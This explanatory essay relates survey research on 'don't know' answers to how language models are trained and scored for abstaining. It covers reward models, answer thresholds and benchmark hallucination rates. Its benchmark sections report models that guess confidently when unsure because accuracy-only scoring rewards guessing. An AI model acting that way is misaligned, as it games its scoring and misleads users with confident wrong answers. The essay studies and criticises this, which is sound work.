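# Survey research on "don't know" answers and what it implies for training AI models to abstain

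## What a "don't know" is, in surveys and in language models

A don't-know response is a respondent's statement that they have no answer or opinion. People give them to survey interviewers, and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give them to users. A health survey might ask people when they last saw a doctor. Someone who went several years ago and kept no record may not be able to answer accurately. "I don't know" is then the best reply, because a specific year would only add a false number to the data.

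A language model can also be asked something it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist who co-wrote the OpenAI paper it summarizes. The chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays are close to random, so if the date appeared rarely or never in a model's training text, the model cannot work it out from anything else it has learned. "I don't know" would have been the better reply here too.

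Survey researchers have disagreed for some sixty years about what a "don't know" response means. The question now has practical importance for developers of language models, because training can make a model give this response more or less often. A developer who wants a model to give it more often needs some idea of what users could learn from it.

### Offered and volunteered don't-knows

A survey designer can include a no-opinion option, such as "don't know" or "haven't thought much about it", among the listed answers. If the designer leaves it out, a respondent without an answer has to volunteer a "don't know". An interviewer can write that down, but a web form may have no place for it.

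To find out how much this choice matters, researchers run a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of the sample get different versions of a question. Because the halves are random, any gap between them that is too large for sampling error comes from the difference between the versions. Suppose a survey asks whether people favor or oppose a treaty on fishing rights. Half the sample hears only those two choices, and 10% volunteer a "don't know". The other half also hears "or do you not have an opinion on that?", and 35% choose that option. About a quarter of the public, then, will give an opinion on the treaty if the question doesn't offer a no-opinion option, but will choose that option if it does. The experiment measures the size of this group very well but doesn't show whether its members had an opinion, and most of the dispute among survey researchers is about those people.

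People who test language models face the same design choice. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs independent tests of AI models, includes an "I don't know" option in one of its multiple-choice tests and now varies its wording across ten alternatives, so the result doesn't depend on a single phrase. Open-ended questions have no list of options, so the model has to generate a "don't know" answer in its own words.

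### Four steps to an answer

Survey methodologists, who study how to collect data by asking people questions, commonly divide the work of answering into four steps. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, set them out for an audience of AI researchers:

1. Comprehension: understanding the question and the response options.
2. Retrieval: searching memory for relevant information.
3. Integration: putting that information together into an answer.
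4. Mapping: fitting the answer to the choices on the form.

A respondent who is asked when they last visited a doctor first has to decide whether a dentist counts. They may then remember a waiting room, a winter coat and an employer they have since left. They can estimate from these details that the visit was about three years ago, and then have to choose among "within the past year", "one to two years ago" and "more than two years ago". People also return to earlier steps, because reading the choices can change how they interpret the question or remind them of another visit.

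Each step can fail, and each failure can end in a "don't know". Respondents may not understand a word in the question. They may remember nothing relevant, or remember enough to form an answer but not make the effort to put it together. Skipping that effort is a form of what survey researchers call satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer without some or all of the thinking that a good answer needs. Respondents may also have an answer that fits none of the choices, or one too sensitive to reveal. All of these people can tick the same box, although only those who remember nothing relevant simply lack information.

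Eckman and colleagues note that respondents do not always have a settled opinion, and that many form one when asked, using whatever the earlier questions or the wording brought to mind. Someone can therefore answer in good faith and still produce a nonattitude, an answer from a person who holds no opinion on the matter.

### Training from human feedback, and its two respondents

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it with human feedback to make it a helpful assistant. In the standard version, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater (a person who scores or compares model answers to produce training data) marks the best one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.

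Next the developer trains a reward model, a second model whose job is to turn those judgments into scores. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

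The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split among raters. A lead of one point predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the language model from changing too much. Some instead use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

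When "I don't know" is one of the answers in a comparison, the reward model scores it like any other answer. A well-fitted reward model will score it one point above a certain kind of wrong answer if raters choose it over that kind 73% of the time, and one point below if they choose it only 27% of the time. In the second case, training will push the language model toward the wrong answer.

So this kind of training has two respondents, and either may not know the answer. The model is asked a user's question, such as when Kalai's birthday is, and the rater is asked which of two replies is better. A rater who sees two different dates for Kalai's birthday probably has no idea which is right. Eckman and colleagues point out that many labeling tasks have no "skip" or "don't know" option, so raters must enter something even when they are unsure. If such raters pick at random, their choices will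 split evenly, and the Bradley-Terry formula will give both dates the same score, just as it would if raters had carefully judged the two answers to be equally good.

Survey findings carry over fairly directly to raters, who read a question on a screen and pick an answer from a list, as people do in a web survey. Eckman and colleagues also list differences. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, whereas raters mostly judge something else. A survey covers many topics and ends when the questions run out, while raters see long runs of similar items and often continue until they choose to stop. There is some direct evidence that question format matters for raters too. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment that randomly assigned raters to different forms for marking tweets as hate speech or offensive language. One form asked for both judgments on a single screen, and another put them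 on separate screens. The separate screens led to higher rates of both labels, as the survey literature would predict, and models trained on those labels performed better on several measures. The experiment did not test don't-know answers, but it shows that a small choice in the design of a form can affect the trained model.

The survey literature offers analogies for a language model's "don't know", and each one needs its own test. A model processes a question and draws on stored information, so "comprehension" and "retrieval" have rough counterparts. But it has no past events of its own, such as a doctor's visit, to remember, and there is no reason to believe that embarrassment or boredom affects it as it does a person in an interview. Training may be a more important difference. Unlike survey respondents, a model is trained over many thousands of rounds to give the kind of reply that human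 raters liked best, and this partly determines how readily it says "I don't know".

### Abstentions, hedges and refusals

AI researchers use "abstention" broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on the subject, defines it as the refusal to answer a query and describes it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, conflicting conclusions and refusals on grounds of harm. The review says a model may abstain because the question is unanswerable (it is ambiguous, or nobody could know the answer), because the model has too little confidence in its answer, or because an answer may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. In the review's formal version, a system designer rates answerability, confidence and fit with human values from 0 to 1, and the system abstains completely if any rating is 0.

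That definition suits an engineer who is building one mechanism to decide when a chatbot should hold back. It is too wide for asking what a "don't know" means, because a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may have the information. A narrower vocabulary keeps the cases apart:

- An abstention is a model's declining to answer because it does not know or cannot tell: "I don't know when Kalai was born."
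- A hedge is an answer with words of uncertainty attached: "It may be in September, but I'm not sure."
- A refusal is a model's declining for any reason, including safety policy: "I can't share personal details about private individuals."

Real replies don't always fit these categories. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for replies like "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". Some researchers detect abstentions by searching for key phrases, and a search for "can't answer" would count that reply as an abstention even if a correct answer followed. Others use human judges or a second model. Studies that use different methods can report different abstention rates for the same behavior.

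If we ignore hedged answers, a factual question put to a model has four possible outcomes: the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly, abstains when it would have been right, or abstains when it would have been wrong.

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **It is able to answer correctly** | Right | Abstained when able (over-abstention) |
| **It is unable to answer correctly** | Wrong | Abstained when unable |

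Over-abstention means abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly, and under-abstention means answering questions on which it is likely to be wrong. A wrong answer is not always under-abstention, because a model that answers whenever it has a 90% chance of being right will still be wrong one time in ten. Methods that reduce one fault can increase the other. Wen and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on examples of abstention makes it better at abstaining but can also cause over-abstention.

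Test results usually show only three outcomes, because the two kinds of abstention look the same from outside. OpenAI gives figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. When the newer model answered, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for the older one. The 52% may include some questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini could have answered. If the two models know about the same amount, there were probably few, since o4-mini attempted nearly all the questions and answered only two percentage points more of them correctly. But this is a guess about one model from the behavior of another.

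### The answer threshold

Whether abstaining pays depends on how the scorer treats each outcome. Let $c$ be the reward for a correct answer, $w$ the reward for a wrong answer and $a$ the reward for an abstention, and let $p$ be the chance that the model's best answer is correct. Answering earns, on average,

$$p\,c + (1-p)\,w,$$

and abstaining earns $a$ for certain. Answering is the better choice when

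$$p\,c + (1-p)\,w > a.$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p\,(c-w) > a-w$. As long as a correct answer earns more than a wrong one, both sides can be divided by $c-w$, which leaves

$$p > p^* = \frac{a-w}{c-w}.$$

The number $p^*$ is the answer threshold, the chance of being right above which answering earns more expected reward than abstaining.

Most tests of models count only correct answers, so $c=1$, $w=0$ and $a=0$. The threshold is then $0/1 = 0$, so a guess with any chance of being right is worth more on average than an abstention. A random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. This is the basis for the argument that scoring by accuracy alone encourages models to guess.

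If a wrong answer loses a point ($w=-1$), the threshold becomes $(0+1)/(1+1) = 0.5$. The model should then answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, and the random birthday guess loses almost a full point on average. With $w=-3$, the threshold is 0.75. A scorer can also leave wrong answers at zero and give partial credit for abstaining; $a=0.25$ puts the threshold at 0.25. On SimpleQA, o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 to 22 when only correct answers count, but trails it by −51 to −4 when each wrong answer loses a point.

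The same formula applies to training from human feedback, with $c$, $w$ and $a$ as the scores that the reward model typically gives to correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, but the threshold depends only on those differences. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 88% of the time, a lead of two points, and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 73% of the time, a lead of one. Then $a-w=1$ and $c-w=3$, and the threshold is one third. Now suppose raters often miss confident errors and prefer them to abstentions. Then $a-w$ is negative, the threshold falls below zero, and the model scores highest on average by answering every question, even if no one intended this.

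The threshold determines whether a model should answer given $p$, its chance of being correct, but the model still has to estimate $p$. If its estimate is poor, it will abstain on some questions it should answer and answer some it should abstain on, even if the threshold is perfectly chosen.

### How often leading models guessed in late 2026

The most current public figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It reports what the firm calls a hallucination rate for each model, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly.

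The rates that the firm announced in October and November 2026 differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The newest figures, from mid-November, are 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

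Lack of knowledge does not explain the high guessing rates. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model that is also among the most knowledgeable on the list, answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46. The net score is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Dividing that by the 32% it did not get right gives a guessing rate of close to 70%.

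The rates also do not simply follow knowledge from one model generation to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy had risen only modestly. Artificial Analysis (2026) then revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous ones, so rates from before and after are not strictly comparable. But GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed with the revision, so the later rise to 59% for its successor looks real. Net scores have risen a lot since the test came out in November 2025. The leading models then scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), and Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54 on a harder set of questions.

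The net score takes off a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 0.5. A model that guesses a lot and one that rarely guesses can therefore get similar scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Argon 46. Their guessing rates imply that Opus was right on about 65% of the questions and wrong on 17%, while Argon was right on 48% and wrong on 2%. Opus gained about as much from its extra correct answers as it lost through its extra errors. If each wrong answer took off three points, which raises the threshold to 0.75, Argon would lead by about 42 to 13. A pharmacist would surely prefer Argon because it makes fewer errors, though a student cramming for a quiz might prefer Opus.

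The guessing rate has its own weakness as a measure, since a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would score a perfect 0%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered ten percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon did, and about three points more incorrectly. Carbon may have learned more of the answers, or Argon may have learned some of them too but abstained anyway. The guessing rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts only wrong answers.

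## The view that "don't know" is an honest report

The simplest way to read a "don't know" is as a true statement. On this view, people who say they have no opinion on a fishing treaty really have none, and people who say they don't know who heads the central bank would only be guessing if they gave a name. Less obviously, the view also holds that many people without an opinion answer anyway, so the errors in a survey lie mostly among its answers, and people who said "don't know" described their own minds better than many who took a side. Most of the famous evidence supports this second claim. Showing that a "don't know" is itself truthful requires separate evidence, which is harder to find.

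### Converse's panel

The argument comes from papers the political scientist Philip Converse published in 1964 and 1970. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate that followed, gives correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between answers two years apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that answers were perfectly stable, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second.

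Converse rejected the explanation that people had changed their minds, partly because the national totals hardly moved, so huge numbers of changes in one direction would have had to cancel out those in the other. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people changed their minds at a steady rate, the changes should accumulate, and a correlation of 0.4 over two years would fall to about 0.16 over four.

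Converse instead proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some people have a real opinion that never changes and everyone else picks a side at random each time. Suppose 20 of 100 people have real opinions and 80 guess. At the second interview, 40 of the guessers switch sides and 40 happen to repeat their first answer, so 60 people look consistent although only 20 have an opinion. The model predicts that half of the 40 switchers will repeat their second answer at the third interview. Among the 60 who looked consistent, all 20 with real opinions and half of the 40 guessers should repeat theirs, for a total of 40 people, or 67%.

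Converse checked predictions of this kind against the 1960 answers. They fit almost perfectly for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and closely enough for the other questions to suggest that only a small third group had truly changed its mind. Smith notes that this reading left up to 80% of the public with no real position.

Converse called the random answers nonattitudes. Converse thought people gave them to hide their ignorance, to please the interviewer or because they felt obliged to give some answer. People who said "don't know" had "self-confessed" nonattitudes. They had no opinion either, but felt less pressure to hide it.

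Critics replied that the questions were at fault. Christopher Achen, who reanalyzed the panel in 1975, blamed most of the instability on poor measurement, since a vague question can draw different answers from someone whose opinion has not changed. Converse pointed out that the same team had written questions on other subjects that drew stable answers, and that candidates for Congress gave coherent answers to similar policy questions. Smith considered the second point weak, because nobody had interviewed the candidates repeatedly. Smith concluded that people range along a continuum from no opinion, through loose and changeable ones, to firm ones. This is more plausible than the black-and-white model, if only because that model has no place for someone who leans slightly to one side. But even on a continuum, many people have little or no opinion and still answer when asked.

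### Opinions on laws that nobody knew

Asking about something on which nobody could have an opinion shows more directly that an answer can be empty. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, should be repealed. Smith reports that 33% of their Cincinnati-area sample took a side anyway. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions", according to the short University of Cincinnati notice *Vanity Fair* (2019), which describes press coverage of the experiment.

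Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two real bills that almost nobody could have heard of, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act. Between 26% and 31% of a national sample gave an opinion. Both teams also tried a version that first offered people the option of saying they had no opinion, and the share taking a side fell to around one in ten. So most people who invent an opinion will give it up if the question makes that easy.

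British researchers found the same behavior at lower rates. Jones reported in the *Spectator*, a British magazine, that 18% offered an opinion when the polling firm YouGov repeated the Public Affairs Act question in Britain. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) asked the British public about two invented bills, and 15% gave an opinion on one and 11% on the other. The answer options included "neither support nor oppose", which some respondents may have used as a way of saying "don't know".

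However, people had reasons for these answers. Smith describes how people supported the Monetary Control Act because they wanted to curb inflation and took the act to be a measure against it. In fact it dealt with bank regulation. Sturgis and Smith likewise found that people worked out a likely meaning and then answered in line with their party loyalties. People were more likely to give an opinion on an invented bill if they called themselves interested in politics, and less likely if they knew more about politics.

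Converse was right that many answers come from people with no opinion on the actual question, but wrong to treat all such answers as random. People who know nothing about a bill can still lean heavily to one side because of its name. An even split among forced answers therefore suggests that people have no opinion, but they may also have none when the split is lopsided.

People also give opinions on real issues they know little about. In a Gallup poll that Smith cites, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was, but 25% did not know whether the budget was balanced. In a study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between 14% and 47% of people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion. Smith warns against reading too much into such figures, because a free-market conservative can oppose a higher minimum wage on principle without knowing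 the current wage.

### Floaters

Schuman and Presser called people "floaters" if they give an opinion unless the question offers a no-opinion option. In the fishing-treaty example, a quarter of the public are floaters. Real experiments give similar numbers. Smith reports that offering the option typically raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. When the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asked people in 1978 to place themselves on a liberal-to-conservative scale, 4.7% said "don't know" without the option and 22.4% with it.

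The honest-report view is that floaters have no opinion, and that offering a "don't know" option only makes this easier to admit. Jon Krosnick's rival account is that many floaters do have an opinion and choose the option to avoid the effort of working it out. Both accounts predict more "don't know" responses when the option is offered, so the answers floaters give when it isn't offered are more useful evidence.

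For *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results*, researchers at the Pew Research Center asked Americans how much confidence they had in Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India. Without a no-opinion option, 34% said they had some confidence and 42% said not too much. When a random half of the sample could also choose "Never heard of this person", those shares fell by 14 and 17 percentage points, while the shares with a lot of confidence or none at all hardly changed. In Australia, the share rating Chinese universities as average compared with those of other wealthy countries fell from 47% to 33% when respondents could answer "Not sure".

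The floaters had therefore been choosing the mildest categories, as people with no opinion would be expected to do. People with weak but real opinions would choose them too. The wording of the Modi option is some evidence against laziness as an explanation, because someone who knew of Modi and just wanted to move on would have had to choose a false statement.

Forcing people to answer can change a survey's result, even when their answers fall in the mild categories. Cobb and Nance (2011), in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, asked 663 adults in North Carolina about joining more regional trade agreements. At first 51% chose "neutral", including about three-quarters of those who never thought about trade. A majority favored the agreements only after the survey pressed the neutral respondents, most of whom had given trade little thought, to take a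 side. Among those who often thought about trade, opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one. Being neutral is not quite the same as not knowing, however, and Cobb and Nance did not randomly vary the question format.

### Elkjær and Wlezien's eight issues

The most thorough recent test is by Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024). In late 2022 they surveyed 4,810 Americans from an online panel that matched the adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone said whether they supported or opposed a policy on each of eight issues:

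- the *Roe v. Wade* ruling on abortion
- border security
- a cut in the capital gains tax
- the estate tax, which falls on inheritances
- an infrastructure bill
- the minimum wage
- military service by transgender people
- COVID vaccine mandates

A random half also saw "don't know" below the two main choices. Both halves could skip any question. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose their predictions after seeing the results.

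Without a "don't know" option, people skipped a question 10 times out of 19,240. With it, they skipped or chose "don't know" 2,868 times (15%). An online survey that only lets people skip will therefore make it look as if almost everyone has an opinion on everything. With the option, the rate of non-answers was 38.5% for the estate tax, 20% for the capital gains tax and roughly 6% to 13% for the other six issues. The option raised non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among people who got at most one of five factual questions about politics right, and by about 10 points among those who got at least four right.

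Krosnick's account also predicts all of this, since people should take more shortcuts when questions are harder or when they know less. Elkjær and Wlezien therefore also asked people how sure they were of each answer, on a four-point scale from "not sure at all" to "extremely sure". If the "don't know" option removes people without real opinions, those who still answer should be surer on average. Across all issues, average confidence was 0.2 standard deviations higher with the option. The gain was smallest for the minimum wage, at 0.07, and largest for the estate tax, at 0.6, where average confidence rose from 3.0 to 3.39 points on the scale.

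These figures allow a rough estimate of how sure the estate-tax floaters felt when they had to answer. Suppose the option does not change the confidence of people who would have answered anyway. If those people, 61.5% of the group, average 3.39 and the whole group averages 3.0, the floaters, who are the other 38.5%, must average about 2.4, between "not very sure" (2) and "fairly sure" (3). The floaters were less certain than everyone else, but they did not say they had no idea. Some may have overstated their confidence to avoid looking foolish, and others probably had a faint leaning.

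The third test was whether the balance of opinion changed. If floaters guess between two sides, forcing them to answer should pull the result toward 50–50. If they have the same opinions as everyone else and are only saving effort, the balance should not change. Among people who took a side, offering a "don't know" option moved the result away from 50–50 on six of the eight issues, mostly by one to three points. Only the three-point shift on vaccine mandates was statistically significant. The average shift across all issues was one point, which sampling error could easily explain.

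Such small shifts look like a defeat for the honest-report view, but the view never predicted large ones. Let $f$ be the share of floaters and $m$ the majority's share among everyone else. If the floaters flip coins, the majority's share in the forced version is

$$(1-f)\,m + \frac{f}{2},$$

which is lower than $m$ by $f\,(m-\tfrac{1}{2})$. With 10% floaters and a 65% majority, the drop is 1.5 points. On three issues (infrastructure, the minimum wage and abortion) Elkjær and Wlezien found shifts of 1.5 to 1.9 points. With about 2,400 people in each half of the sample, a shift on one issue has to reach nearly three points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation. The test was too weak to separate the two accounts for the public as a whole.

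Offering a "don't know" option was more likely to change the results among the least informed respondents, because more of them are floaters. In this group, the option shifted support by 5.6 points on the infrastructure bill, 7.2 on abortion and 10 on the estate tax. They split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when they had to choose, but when "don't know" was available, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep it. Support among the best-informed respondents barely changed on any of these issues. On infrastructure and abortion, offering the option changed which of the two groups appeared more supportive.

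The estate-tax shift is too large for random guessing alone to explain. Such guessing could have moved the result from 39% to nearly 50% only if about nine in ten people in the group were floaters. More likely, chance enlarged the estimate, or floaters leaned toward keeping the tax when they had to choose, as people leaned to one side on the Monetary Control Act.

Elkjær and Wlezien attribute the differences between issues to salience, or how prominent an issue is in public life. On a salient issue, most people have an opinion or can form one quickly, so forcing an answer does little harm, and Krosnick may be right about those who choose "don't know". On an obscure issue, many people have nothing to draw on. This explanation fits the "don't know" rates and the confidence ratings well, but it fits the balance of opinion less well. People felt surest about abortion, with 98% fairly or extremely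 sure, yet it had one of the largest shifts among the least informed. The capital gains tax had the second-highest "don't know" rate and showed no shift in the expected direction.

On opinion questions, someone who says "don't know" may understand the issue well but be unable to choose. Smith reports that the 1956 election study recorded such people separately, and they made up about a third of those who took no side. In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers classed 45% of "don't know" responses as ambivalent. These people are also being honest, but they do not lack information. If forced to choose, they would probably divide fairly evenly, like people who had never heard of the issue.

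### Questions with right answers

Factual questions avoid this difficulty because a forced answer is either right or wrong. Political scientists have argued over such questions since Jeffery Mondak and colleagues suggested that "don't know" answers hide knowledge. In their view, cautious people decline to answer when they have only partial knowledge, while bolder people guess and sometimes get credit. They recommended that surveys stop offering "don't know" as an option.

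Robert Luskin and John Bullock tested whether "don't know" is an honest report in two national survey experiments that discouraged some respondents from saying it. *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011), a blog post on the study, quotes their conclusion that this improved the picture of public knowledge "only slightly" on open-ended questions and "spuriously" on closed-ended ones. The improvement on closed-ended questions was spurious because some guesses are right by luck. If 90 people who know nothing must pick one of three names, about 30 will pick the right one and appear to know the answer. Extra correct answers to open-ended questions are more likely to reflect real knowledge, because there is no list to pick from. Luskin and Bullock found few of these, and wrote that anyone hoping for "large caches of hidden knowledge" should look elsewhere.

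Patrick Sturgis, Nick Allum and Patten Smith ran an even simpler test in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007). They let people choose "don't know" and then asked those who did for their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance. This is the strongest evidence for the honest-report view because the guesses came directly from people who had said they did not know. Jessee (2017), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, used a statistical model to look for the same partial knowledge. Elkjær and Wlezien summarize the result as much the same as Luskin and Bullock's, and add that personality differences did not matter.

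Adam Brown and Jeremy Pope found an exception when they repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option* (2021). They got the same result on two online survey platforms, but workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, did hide knowledge behind "don't know". Brown and Pope attribute this to the workers' long experience of attention checks and other quality controls, which had taught them to avoid errors. People who have learned that mistakes are penalized can therefore say "don't know" even when they know something.

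Matthew Graham's *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) helps explain how both results can be true. Graham examined 161 questions from 11 surveys conducted between 1993 and 2019. When many people said "don't know" to a question, those who did answer tended to be unsure as well. The share of "don't know" answers explained about half of the variation between questions in how confident the other respondents were, and more than 90% in a set of questions about two recent presidents and ten contenders for the 2020 Democratic nomination.

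Graham draws on a threshold model, in which people say "don't know" when their confidence falls below some level. Suppose confidence is spread evenly from 40 to 100 on an easy question and from 20 to 80 on a harder one. If everyone's threshold is 50, about 17% say "don't know" to the easy question and 50% to the harder one. Those who still answer have an average confidence of 75 on the easy question and 65 on the harder one. The same shift in confidence raises the "don't know" rate and lowers the confidence of those who answer, as Graham found in real surveys.

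In this model, a "don't know" is an honest report of being too unsure to answer, but people who say it may still know something relevant. How much they know depends on how sure they must be before they will answer. If that threshold is low, only people with practically nothing to go on will say "don't know", and their guesses will be close to chance, as in the experiment by Sturgis and colleagues. If it is high, as it seems to be for Mechanical Turk workers, some people who say "don't know" will know more than that answer suggests.

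### The prediction for a model

Researchers can test the honest-report view on a language model by asking it factual questions, noting which ones it abstains on, and then asking those again with an instruction to give its best guess. If "I don't know" means that the model has no answer, its accuracy on these questions should be near chance, which is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and close to zero for most open-ended questions.

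The chance baseline has to account for clues in the question itself. A model that has never seen a particular Polish-sounding name can still guess that the person is from Poland and often be right, just as survey respondents worked out a meaning for the Monetary Control Act from its title. A fair baseline is the accuracy of someone who sees the question but knows nothing else about its subject.

Accuracy well above that baseline would mean that the model had some of the answers, but not necessarily that its abstentions were dishonest. A model with a threshold of 0.5 should abstain when it has a 40% chance of being right, even though a forced guess would then succeed 40% of the time. Like a Mechanical Turk worker's, its "I don't know" would be an accurate report of low confidence from a respondent with reason to avoid errors. Graham's results suggest a second prediction, that the answers a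 model does give should be less reliable on subjects where it abstains more often.

OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA show how much could depend on the first prediction. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and abstained on 52%. If it had no answer to the questions on which it abstained, forcing it to guess would leave its accuracy close to 22%. If it could guess a third of them correctly, its accuracy would rise to about 39%.

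## The view that "don't know" often saves effort

People asked whether the government should cut the capital gains tax can think through what they know about it and pick a side, or they can say "don't know" and get to the next question sooner. The social psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that many people who say "don't know" have relevant knowledge but want to avoid the work of thinking it through, whereas the honest-report view holds that they have none. If Krosnick is right, a survey that offers "don't know" loses opinions that people could have given, and its designers should usually leave the option out.

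### Krosnick's theory of satisficing

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, introduced the idea of satisficing in 1956. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied it to surveys and remarked that researchers knew little about how respondents manage the demands of survey questions. Krosnick set out the full theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys* (1991). The theory starts from the fact that answering well can take real mental work. People who have already answered many questions may lower their standards and put less effort into the rest.

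They can do this to two degrees. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps of answering, but less thoroughly. They may take the first choice that seems acceptable, or agree with whatever statement the interviewer reads. In strong satisficing, people skip retrieval and integration and look for a reply that needs no thought about the subject. They may say "don't know", give every item in a list the same rating, favor keeping things as they are, or pick an answer at random, which Krosnick called "mental coin-flipping".

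A survey that drops its no-opinion option removes one shortcut but leaves the others. Some of the people who would have chosen that option will now think about the question, and others will answer at random. Krosnick's advice to leave the option out works only if most of these people think about the question, and that does not follow from the theory alone.

Satisficing should be more common when the task is difficult and when respondents have low ability or low motivation. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, a review of research on the theory, write Krosnick's version as a ratio:

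$$P(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1 \times \text{task difficulty}}{(a_2 \times \text{ability}) \times (a_3 \times \text{motivation})}$$

The constants $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are weights for the three factors. The ratio can be larger than 1, so it is a sketch of how the factors combine, not a literal probability. Unlike the verbal theory, the formula specifies that ability and motivation multiply. If the difficulty and all the weights are 1, someone with ability 1 and motivation 1 scores 1, and someone with ability 0.5 and the same motivation scores 2. If both lose half their motivation during a long interview, the first person's score rises from 1 to 2 and the second person's from 2 to 4. Boredom should therefore raise scores most among people who already find the questions hard.

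The honest-report view also predicts more "don't know" responses to hard questions and from less able people, because people are more likely to have no answer in both cases. The two accounts differ in their predictions about motivation. Respondents who have become bored have much the same opinions as they did half an hour earlier, so if they say "don't know" more often, the cause is probably something other than a lack of opinions.

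### Nine experiments in three surveys

The best-known test is *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002), which analyzed nine experiments from three household surveys. Each experiment offered a no-opinion option to some respondents but not others. The researchers examined who chose the option and whether the remaining answers were better. If the option removes empty answers, the rest should be more stable over time and depend more on what the question says.

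In the first study, offering the option raised "don't know" responses by 4 to 12 percentage points, depending on the question. The researchers then compared people's answers at two points in time, much as Converse had, and found a consistency of .73 with the option and .70 without it.

To judge whether .03 is a small difference, the researchers simulated what the consistency would have been if people who choose "don't know" when it is offered had answered at random when it was not. The result was .59, so random answers would have lowered consistency by .14. The actual drop was about a fifth of that.

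This could mean that about a fifth of the extra answers were random and the rest were as stable as everyone else's. Or it could mean that all the extra respondents had somewhat less stable opinions than average, with a consistency of about .57 instead of .73. Either way, most floaters in this study were not the random responders of Converse's black-and-white model.

But stable answers do not have to come from existing opinions. People who supported the Monetary Control Act because of its name would probably have done the same if an interviewer had asked them again a month later. The simulation rules out the idea that most of the extra answers were random, but it cannot show whether people already had an opinion or formed the same one twice from the question's wording.

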